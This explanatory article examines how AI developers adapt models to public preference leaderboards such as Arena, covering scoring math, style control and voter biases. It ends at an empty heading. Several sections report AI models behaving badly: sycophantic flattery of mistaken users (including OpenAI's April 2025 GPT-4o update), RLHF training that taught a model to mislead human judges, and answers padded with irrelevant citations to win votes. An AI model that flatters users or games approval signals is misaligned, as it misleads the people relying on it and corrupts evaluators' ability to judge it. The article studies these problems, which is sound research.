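# How AI developers adapt models to public human-preference leaderboards, and what the leaderboards reward

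## How votes become a ranking and what a high rank is worth

A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models that an operator computes from people's choices between pairs of answers. The largest is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. Anyone can visit the site, type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates a score for each model from millions of these votes and ranks the models by score. The companies that build the models care a good deal about their rank. They can raise it by making a better model, but also by making one that wins more votes without being better, or by choosing carefully which versions to submit, so a higher rank does not necessarily mean a better model.

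Preference leaderboards grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of these benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' account of their method, points out that such questions can leak into training data over time and that much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. Having real users ask fresh questions and judge the responses avoids both problems. However, users may not know the answer to what they asked, which causes much of the trouble with preference leaderboards.

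### From a vote to a score

Arena doesn't suggest topics, so a user can ask anything in her own words, such as whether her landlord may keep her deposit. Two models answer side by side, and she can keep chatting with both until she has a favourite. She then votes for one of them, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after she votes. Arena calls this comparison a battle and builds everything else from it. Chiang and colleagues discarded conversations that mentioned a model or a company by name, because the voter would no longer be judging blind. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The founders expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers.

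The way Arena gathers votes has changed since. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began in March 2026 to turn 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and these votes have counted since 12 May. They come with longer and harder questions, more of them about code. They also brought two biases: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company that had written the earlier part of the chat had an advantage. Arena estimates both effects and takes them out of the scores. (Style control, which removes the estimated effect of features such as an answer's length, works in much the same way.)

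To get from votes to scores Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $\xi_m$ for the strength of model $m$. Then

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning. Adding the same amount to every strength does not change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Arena publishes the strengths on a chess-like scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The Arena score is therefore the strength $\xi$ times $400/\ln 10$ (about 174) plus a constant, and a model that leads another by $\Delta$ points should win a share $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of their battles.

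Models' strengths can't be observed directly, so Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the votes cast most probable. With only two models, if A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B, the best estimate of A's chance of winning is 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. Suppose a third model, C, loses to B as often as B loses to A. The two leads add up to 200 points, which implies that A beats C 76% of the time. If voters prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The fitted scores are then a compromise in which each model's predicted number of wins, over all its battles, equals its actual number. A single score can therefore hide that a model does well against some rivals and badly against others.

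Arena does not draw every pair of models equally often, and without a correction the frequent pairs would dominate the fit. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. Arena promises, in the rules set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, that scores stay unbiased however it sets these probabilities. That is a fair description of what the estimate aims at, but a model with few battles still gets a less precise score.

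The confidence interval shows how uncertain a score is. Arena published its ranking code when it was still called LMArena, and the code computes a 95% interval around each score. If Arena could collect new votes many times from the same sort of users on the same sort of questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give. A vote between two evenly matched models is like a coin toss, with a standard deviation of one half, and near even odds one point of score shifts the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points. The interval is therefore roughly $\pm 680/\sqrt{n}$ points for a model with $n$ votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. In a table from November 2026, Arena gives ±10 for a model with 4,273 votes and ±5 for one with 20,779, which matches the calculation to the nearest point.

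The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If voters systematically prefer a wrong answer in a friendly tone, more votes will make Arena's estimate of that preference more precise but won't correct for it.

### How little separates the leaders

Small gaps in score mean very little in any one battle:

| Lead in Arena score | Share of battles the higher model should win |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 50.6% |
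| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 34 points | 54.9% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

The table includes a row for 34 points because that was the gap between first and fifteenth place on 22 November 2026. On that day Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first at 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth at 1,493. Voters comparing the first and fifteenth models would prefer the fifteenth 45 times in 100. In the Arena (2026) ranking for questions about software and IT services, the top two models were one point apart.

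Scores are even closer further down the first page. The models in sixth to tenth place, all from Anthropic, scored between 1,504 and 1,501. Four more points, or about six extra wins in every thousand battles, would have lifted the tenth model to sixth. A model can also lose places without losing any points. In the table that Arena (2026) had published four days earlier, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was tenth with 1,498. It still had 1,498 on 22 November but was twelfth, because Claude Fable 5.2 had entered above it and Gemini 3.8 Flash had gained one point and overtaken it.

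The gap between the top models also seems to have narrowed over the year. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that the first-ranked model won 58% of the time against the twentieth. In the November table with the intervals, 39 points separate first and twentieth place, which corresponds to a win rate of 55.6%. Margins this small are sensitive to how ties are handled. When Arena leaves ties out of the calculation, the leader's margin over fourth place grows from 19 points to 24.

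Since November 2025, Arena has shown this uncertainty by printing a rank spread beside each rank, giving the best and worst places that the intervals allow. A model's worst place is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. Its best place is one plus the number whose lower limit is above its upper limit. The leader in the table with intervals, at 1,526±10, has a lower limit of 1,516. Two rivals have upper limits above that (1,527 and 1,517), so the leader could be anywhere from first to third. The model in ninth place, at 1,497±4, could be anywhere from fourth to twentieth. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

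Each model's 95% interval is calculated separately, so about twenty of the 427 should miss the model's true score. Chiang and colleagues noted that a ranking strictly requires wider intervals that hold for all models at once. A new model can also join the list after 1,000 votes, when its interval is still around ±22 points, though Arena says it typically collects more votes than that. Headlines quote the rank rather than the rank spread, which is also quick to read but shows the uncertainty.

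### The company behind the ranking

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started collecting votes in April 2023. It became a company in 2025 and that September launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses its users' votes and conversations to give buyers a detailed analysis of how models perform. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. That was nearly three times its valuation the previous May, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Annualized revenue had reached $100 million by the end of June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, although the chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by use, so the income is not guaranteed to recur. The latest round, in October 2026, raised $200 million at a valuation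 of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

The developers that Arena ranks also pay it for evaluations. Constantin says AI labs and other businesses buy the service, and Felicis, an investment firm with a stake in Arena, advertises that "the world's leading model developers" use it. Google was already supporting the project in 2024, before it became a company. TechCrunch drew attention to this relationship in the headline *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

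The conflict of interest affects Arena's rules more than its calculation of the ranking. The votes come from the public, and a developer cannot buy them from Arena. The company has also released its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on the public portion. LMArena promised to remain "a neutral, open, community-driven space" when it relaunched its site with new funding. But Arena decides how often a model appears in battles, how many unreleased versions a developer may try out, and who receives the conversations afterwards. Paying customers have a stake in each of those decisions, and the released code does not show why Arena made them.

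### What a high rank brings

The most obvious benefit of a high rank is publicity. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the education company DeepLearning.AI titled its report *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. TechCrunch credits the ranking with "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles". Companies may also have to explain a poor rank. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed on a podcast why the released version of Llama 4 ranked lower on Arena than an earlier version. He said the released model "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This implies that the earlier version did have such tuning, and that Meta thought a high rank worth some engineering work.

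Customers see the ranking when they choose a model. Arena lists prices next to the scores and recommends models for different types of buyer. In November it labelled Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro a "Daily Driver", with nearly the performance of the best models at a tenth of the price. The model was 46 points behind the leader, so it should still win 43 of every 100 battles against the leader. Such a recommendation may be worth more to a smaller developer than a few places in the main ranking.

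In Hays and colleagues' theory of what developers want, a developer gains from having the top model on any list that some group of buyers consults. Such a list might cover all models, only those below a certain price, or only those with open weights, which anyone can download. This explains why OpenAI entered open-weight models that could not outrank its own flagship. They also cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies take the rankings seriously as a signal of quality.

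This evidence shows that a high rank attracts attention, but it is hard to estimate how much money that attention brings in. The article on Gemini 3 Pro also reported that the model beat its rivals on other benchmarks, so those results and Google's reach would also have contributed to its sales. Even without an exact figure, if four points can move a model up four places, and higher places bring headlines, a developer has reason to look for the easiest way to gain four points.

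### Preferred, helpful and honest

Whether easily gained points do any harm depends on what the ranking is for. Its readers mostly want to know which model will serve them best, and no leaderboard measures that directly.

An answer is *helpful* to the extent that it gets the person who asked closer to what they wanted, as they would judge after checking the answer and acting on it. An answer is *honest* to the extent that the model asserts only what its information supports, expresses as much doubt as that information warrants, and creates no false impression about its sources or what it has done. "I don't know" may be honest but of little help, while sound advice with an invented citation is helpful but dishonest. An honest answer can also be wrong, because a model can repeat in good faith an error from its training data.

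A third description, *preferred by voters*, means that somebody chose one of two texts, usually within minutes. The tenant votes before she has written to her landlord, and Arena does not record how the dispute ends. She may well choose an answer that firmly says she will get her money back over one that says it depends on her lease and where she lives.

An early study by Chiang and colleagues compared votes with more careful judgement. Berkeley graduate students rejudged 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models. They judged blind, with a search engine and three to five minutes for each battle. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, and with one another in 79% to 90%. The paper attributes most of this difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Against Llama-2-13B, the weaker of the two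 opponents, voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the wins, while the two students gave it 87% and 89%. On Arena's scale, the voters' figure amounts to a lead of about 250 points, and the students' figures to 330 and 370. The votes therefore ranked these two models correctly but understated the gap between them. Similar errors could reverse the order of models only a few points apart. The study also did not test what happens once developers try to influence the votes.

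A developer that wants a higher rank has five options. It can improve the model, so that people who check the answers would also find them better. It can adjust the style of answers, such as their length, layout or tone, to win votes. It can train on the prompts and votes that Arena releases or shares, so that the model does especially well on the kind of question Arena's users ask. It can test variants privately under code names, which Arena's rules allow, and release the one that scores best. Or it can enter several variants on the public list, where each is scored on a separate sample of votes and gives the developer another chance of a lucky score.

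## What voters reward besides a better answer

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, ranked sixth on Arena, while Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model from Anthropic, ranked sixteenth. Anecdotal experience suggested that the Claude models deserved to rank higher. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, suspected that some models were winning votes with long, neatly formatted answers. To test this, it changed how it calculated the scores, as described in *Does style matter?* (2024).

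### Separating style from the rest of a vote

The method, called style control, adds features of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS picked four: an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. If $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, then

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\xi_A-\xi_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)}},\qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}$$

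The strengths $\xi$ mean the same as before, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly feature $k$ is associated with winning. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales each $z_k$ so that one unit is one standard deviation, and estimates $\xi$ and $\gamma$ together.

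This works because a model's answers vary in style. Suppose Claude usually writes less than GPT-4o-mini but occasionally writes more. If it wins more often when it writes more, $\gamma$ for length comes out positive, and Claude's strength no longer has to account for the votes it loses when it is brief. If each model's answers never varied in length, it would be hard to tell from the votes whether a model won because of length or something else.

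LMSYS fitted the model three times, with different sets of features:

| Feature | All four features | Layout only | Length only | Worth in Arena points (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 4 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 3 |

The last column is the coefficient times 174, the same conversion used for any other strength. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets an advantage equivalent to 43 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. If model A's answers are always that much longer than model B's, and A wins 64% of their battles, A leads by 100 points in the ordinary ranking but by 57 with style control. Lists seem to matter much more when length isn't controlled for, because long answers tend to contain more of them.

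### How the ranking moved

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 → 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The three models in the table that fell on the overall list are all small, cheap members of their families. This may be because a small model can learn the layout of a larger model's answers more easily than the larger model's knowledge. Claude 3 Opus had lost places mostly because its answers had a plain layout. Controlling for length alone raised it only to fourteenth place, while controlling for layout alone raised it to eighth. A feature with a small coefficient can still change a model's rank a lot if the model uses it much more or much less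 than its rivals do.

At first users had to switch style control on. It had become the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard. Style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently, so Arena returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied the matter.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, extended the method to emoji and tone. A Google model sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length stayed nearly the same, at 0.238. The coefficients for tone were 0.029 for very positive answers, −0.026 for neutral ones and −0.043 for negative ones, while emoji made practically no difference. Under the extended method, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

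The effect looks much larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But these figures don't account for which model wrote the answer. LMArena had noticed that recent models were more expressive than older ones, so some of the cheerful answers may have won because a better model wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to requests like "roast me", where the user asked for an insult.

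The two terms added in May 2026 concern the setting of a battle rather than how the answers are written. They adjust for the left-hand and same-organisation advantages in battles inserted into one-model chats. Arena applies both terms on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but did not say how large either effect was.

The left-hand side seems to have an advantage only in these inserted battles. In ordinary Arena battles, researchers estimated that the right-hand side had an advantage of about half a percentage point. Perhaps users who never asked for a comparison want to get back to the chat and pick the answer they see first. Position doesn't change an answer's quality, so Arena can safely remove the effect. The advantage for the same organisation is harder to judge. Users may favour the model because they liked the related model's earlier answers, or it may continue the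 conversation better.

### What voters like

Longer answers might simply be more accurate. To separate the two effects, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 128,317 English-language battles that Arena had released from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, then estimated how accuracy and thirteen features of style affect the vote.

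Accuracy mattered most, but mainly when one of the answers was bad. If two answers are otherwise alike, an average voter picks one scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases. A perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, whereas an answer one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long, judging by the spread of lengths in the data) wins 60% of the time. The effects add up in this model, so an average voter would slightly prefer the answer scored 7 to the perfect one if it were that much longer. Answers that express doubt do slightly worse, winning about 47.5% of the time.

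The accuracy scores are imperfect. When the researchers grouped them into low, middle and high, a second language model agreed with the first on 81% of answers. Errors in the scores make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are.

Voters also disagree about style. An answer with a table beats the same answer without one 54% of the time, yet 42% of voters prefer no table. 46% of voters dislike emoji, so a developer that adds them to every answer may gain a few votes overall while annoying nearly half its users. Voters disagree less about length, since only 9% prefer shorter answers. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of voters give accuracy no weight, though this depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. They then simulated users who had to choose one of ten models for all their questions, and for 53% of these users the best choice was not the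 model that suits the average user.

French voters have somewhat similar tastes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that works much like Arena. When they considered only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, which means a 54% chance in an otherwise even contest. When they added measures of length and language, the increase in odds for bold text fell to 11%. In that analysis, one standard deviation more length went with 8% higher odds, and one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary went with 17% higher odds.

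The figure for length is small largely because of the choice of features, so it contradicts LMSYS less than it seems to. Length had the largest coefficient when the researchers first added it to the formatting features. That coefficient shrank when they also included language measures that overlap with length, such as the share of distinct words in an answer. The estimated effect of length therefore depends on what else is in the regression.

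Bold text was most strongly associated with winning on politics and law, where it raised the odds by 64% and 44%, compared with 15% on education. It also mattered more in short conversations. In an analysis of formatting alone, Zilinskas and colleagues found that it raised the odds by 30% when users voted after a single question but by only 7% when they voted after several. Users who have seen two models respond to corrections can judge them on more than layout. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't.

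The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. But knowing about style barely helped predict individual votes. The regression with formatting alone classified 63.5% of battles correctly, and the one with all the features classified 64.2%. When models' scores are close, a preference can change their ranking even if it is too weak to show in most battles.

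A survey limited to broad qualities can miss these tastes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public dataset in which 1,396 people said what mattered to them in an AI's answers, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. On average, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and factual accuracy at 89. They were not asked about length, formatting or the language of refusals, but these features correlated with their ratings at least as strongly as the text measures meant to capture the qualities they were asked about.

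The stated priorities were still meaningful, because people who cared about a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it. The text measures may have been too crude to pick up that quality. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings.

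*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) identifies voters' tastes without starting from a fixed list of features. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a text's numerical representation into a small number of active features that people can interpret. Across seven datasets, a few of these features accounted for most of what less transparent models could predict about people's choices. Arena's users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, which the paid annotators behind two other datasets disliked.

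*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that Arena's voters favour clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness. Thoroughness and conciseness conflict, and the mix of preferences varies with the topic. The preference for longer answers also varies in strength. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and politeness, sentiment and refusals made little difference. These averages can't show how much length helps when two models are equally good, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone shares the tastes of Arena's users.

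### Crowds, experts and careless votes

The Berkeley students who rejudged battles for Arena's founders disagreed with the original voters in roughly a fifth of cases. A vote can differ from a careful judgement because the voter didn't try or missed an error, or because there is no right answer, and the reason matters for the ranking.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated voters who make no effort by replacing 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random choices. Two of the three models they followed moved by five places. Random votes pull every win rate towards one half, so a true 64% would appear as 62.6%. This brings the scores closer together but should not reverse their order on average. The movements probably had more to do with small gaps between scores and limited data, since the three models together appeared in less than a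 tenth of the battles. More votes would reduce this problem.

On some questions even careful people disagree, so there is no expert verdict to compare the crowd's votes with. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students rated thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The highest value for any quality and any pair of models was 0.27, and several were below zero.

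Missed errors are more worrying because they can consistently favour the same kind of answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than brevity, because a reader has to know the relevant fact or look it up.

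### Why a style coefficient need not be bias

Zilinskas and colleagues found that removing the effect of style did not bring the ranking closer to results on tests with checkable answers, as would be expected if style only misled voters. They compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for the 38 models that appear in both. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after controlling for length and language too. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The test is weak because some comparisons involved only ten models and GPT-5.3 was missing from the index. Many benchmarks also concern mathematics or code, where a model can do well without explaining anything clearly. Still, the test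 gives no support to the idea that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

The difficulty lies in what the regression can observe. Let $\Delta q$ be the difference in helpfulness between two answers, which nobody records, and let $a$ be the weight that voters give it. Let $z$ be the difference in length and $b$ the pull of length for its own sake. The log-odds of winning are then $a\,\Delta q + b z$. Now suppose that longer answers also tend to be more helpful, so that, leaving chance aside, $\Delta q$ equals a fixed difference between the two models plus $cz$. Substituting this gives

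$$\log\frac{\Pr(A\text{ wins})}{\Pr(B\text{ wins})}=(\text{difference between the models})+(b+ac)\,z$$

The regression therefore estimates $\gamma = b+ac$, and the votes can't show how much of the sum is $b$ and how much is $ac$. The 0.249 that LMSYS found for length could mean that voters prefer long answers even though they are no more helpful ($b=0.249$, $c=0$). It could equally mean that long answers are more helpful and that voters reward only the helpfulness ($b=0$, $ac=0.249$). In the second case, style control would take 43 points from a model that had earned them. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

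Waiting time raises the same uncertainty. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, whose users preferred answers that took longer to load. They may have taken the wait as a sign of thought. When Scale AI controlled for loading time, the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh place. But a model that reasons before it answers needs more time, and Claude's thinking versions won more often on difficult questions, so the adjustment may have removed part of a real improvement along with the bias.

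In another case from the same leaderboard, adjusting for formatting seems clearly right. OpenAI's o3 formatted its answers inconsistently when used through the company's API, and Scale AI showed them to voters unchanged. Controlling for formatting raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. People using a product that handles the formatting would never have seen the inconsistency.

Most style effects probably reflect both presentation and the quality of the answer. When Fradkin and colleagues left accuracy and style out of their regression, it showed a clear voter preference for models with higher benchmark scores. Adding them roughly halved that preference. More capable models thus seem to win partly because their answers are more accurate and partly because they are better presented, and controlling for everything correlated with presentation would remove some of what makes these models better.

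An operator could test the effect of layout by taking one answer, adding or removing headings and bold text without changing the words, and showing the versions to voters at random. Any difference in votes would then come from the layout. Both LMSYS and the French researchers have called for randomised trials, and the French researchers recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side in the meantime. Length is harder to test because tripling the length of an answer also changes its content.

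Even if layout alone wins votes, voters may not be making a mistake. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had read. An experiment would have to record what happens after the vote to show whether bold text helps readers or merely impresses them. For instance, it might check whether tenants are more likely to write to their landlord in time when the deadline is in bold.

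## Whether voters reward honest answers

Voters' preference for bold text does little harm if the text is true. Their preferences matter more when they favor the less honest answer. The tenant who wants her deposit back might believe an invented rule, trust a link she never opens, enjoy being told she is in the right, mistake a firm tone for knowledge, or vote against a model whose reply is "I don't know". Researchers have mostly studied these cases separately, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

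### False claims

Voters can only punish errors they notice. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested how well people notice them. They prepared a correct and a false answer to each of 36 everyday questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Each of the 599 participants rated one answer to each of 18 questions. The median participant finished in under 17 minutes, or less than a minute per answer. Many Arena voters probably also spend less than a minute on each answer.

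On a five-point scale, participants rated the correct answers 0.82 points more accurate than the false ones and were 0.75 points more satisfied with them. They therefore noticed many of the errors, but the averages imply that satisfaction with false answers was still about 3.0, the middle of the scale, compared with about 3.75 for correct ones.

Errors are harder to catch when checking takes work, and training might make them even harder to catch. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They build a reward model that predicts what people will approve of, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, this way, using a reward model built from Arena votes. Thirty-five paid readers had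 three minutes per question to judge the model's answers about long passages. Training hardly made the model more accurate, but the share of answers that readers approved rose by 9.4 percentage points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, readers accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

This result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people. But the experiment is no longer good evidence of how strong that incentive is, and its models are several generations old.

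This criticism applies less to the data on how people check code. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that students judging a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it, whereas the dataset they used has about 34 per problem. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with the results of the full tests (0.49). If most voters also rely on a few simple tests, they will miss the same errors.

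### Citations that don't support the claim

Arena has a separate leaderboard for models that search the web and cite what they find. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes from the leaderboard's first seven weeks and found that answers with more citations tended to win. This would be reasonable if voters were rewarding better evidence.

The researchers had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims. The model compared each claim with its cited web page and decided whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of claims of each kind to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does with length and headings. The coefficient was 0.29 for supported claims and 0.27 for claims with irrelevant citations. Either coefficient corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning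 an otherwise even battle, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Perhaps some voters noticed them, or perhaps there were too few such citations to measure an effect.

Some of the irrelevant citations came close to supporting the claim. A model might cite a page on a related subject, or draw a conclusion that went slightly beyond the source. A voter would have to read the page closely to notice. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that the analysis is correlational. Models that cite heavily may write better answers in other ways. A more direct test would show voters the same answer with different links.

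### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when an independent judgement would serve them better. Changing an answer after a user objects isn't always sycophantic, since the user may be right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts changes from correct to wrong answers separately from changes from wrong to correct ones.

People seem to like sycophantic models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. The results were similar whether participants read a hypothetical exchange or chatted with the model.

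*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the experiment closest to an Arena battle. In it, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the picks, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Arena asks voters which answer is better, so some of these people might have voted differently there.

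In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, that differed only in their instructions. They measured how often each version still gave the correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. They also described 1,591 personal conflicts to the model from both sides and counted how often it told each party that they were not at fault. In addition, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher the ratings were than those of the version told to put accuracy first.

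| Instructions | Correct after pressure | Sided with both parties | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 19% | – | – |
| None | 59.6% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive | 44.7% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Agree and validate | 8.7% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants liked the accurate version least, but they did not like the two sycophantic versions any better than the one without special instructions. That version was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, where a neutral model would do so half the time. A developer starting from such a model might lose some approval by removing flattery and gain little by adding more.

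However, the ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks. Participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week, where the model had no correct answer to abandon. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself.

None of these experiments used Arena's votes. How much sycophancy could affect the ranking depends on how many prompts reveal what the user thinks. A request for a Python script gives a model little to agree with, but a tenant who writes "my landlord can't just keep my deposit, can he?" clearly hopes to hear that he can't.

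### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that accidentally made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

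OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

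OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good.

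OpenAI was optimising for users' ratings inside its own product, not for a public leaderboard. Unlike Arena's voters, people who rate answers in ChatGPT know whose model they are using. We therefore can't tell from this episode how the update would have ranked on Arena. We also can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The episode does show that a leading developer can make a model more sycophantic without meaning to, and that users' preferences in a short test may not reveal the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests can include side-by-side comparisons, which are much like Arena's battles.

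### Confident wording

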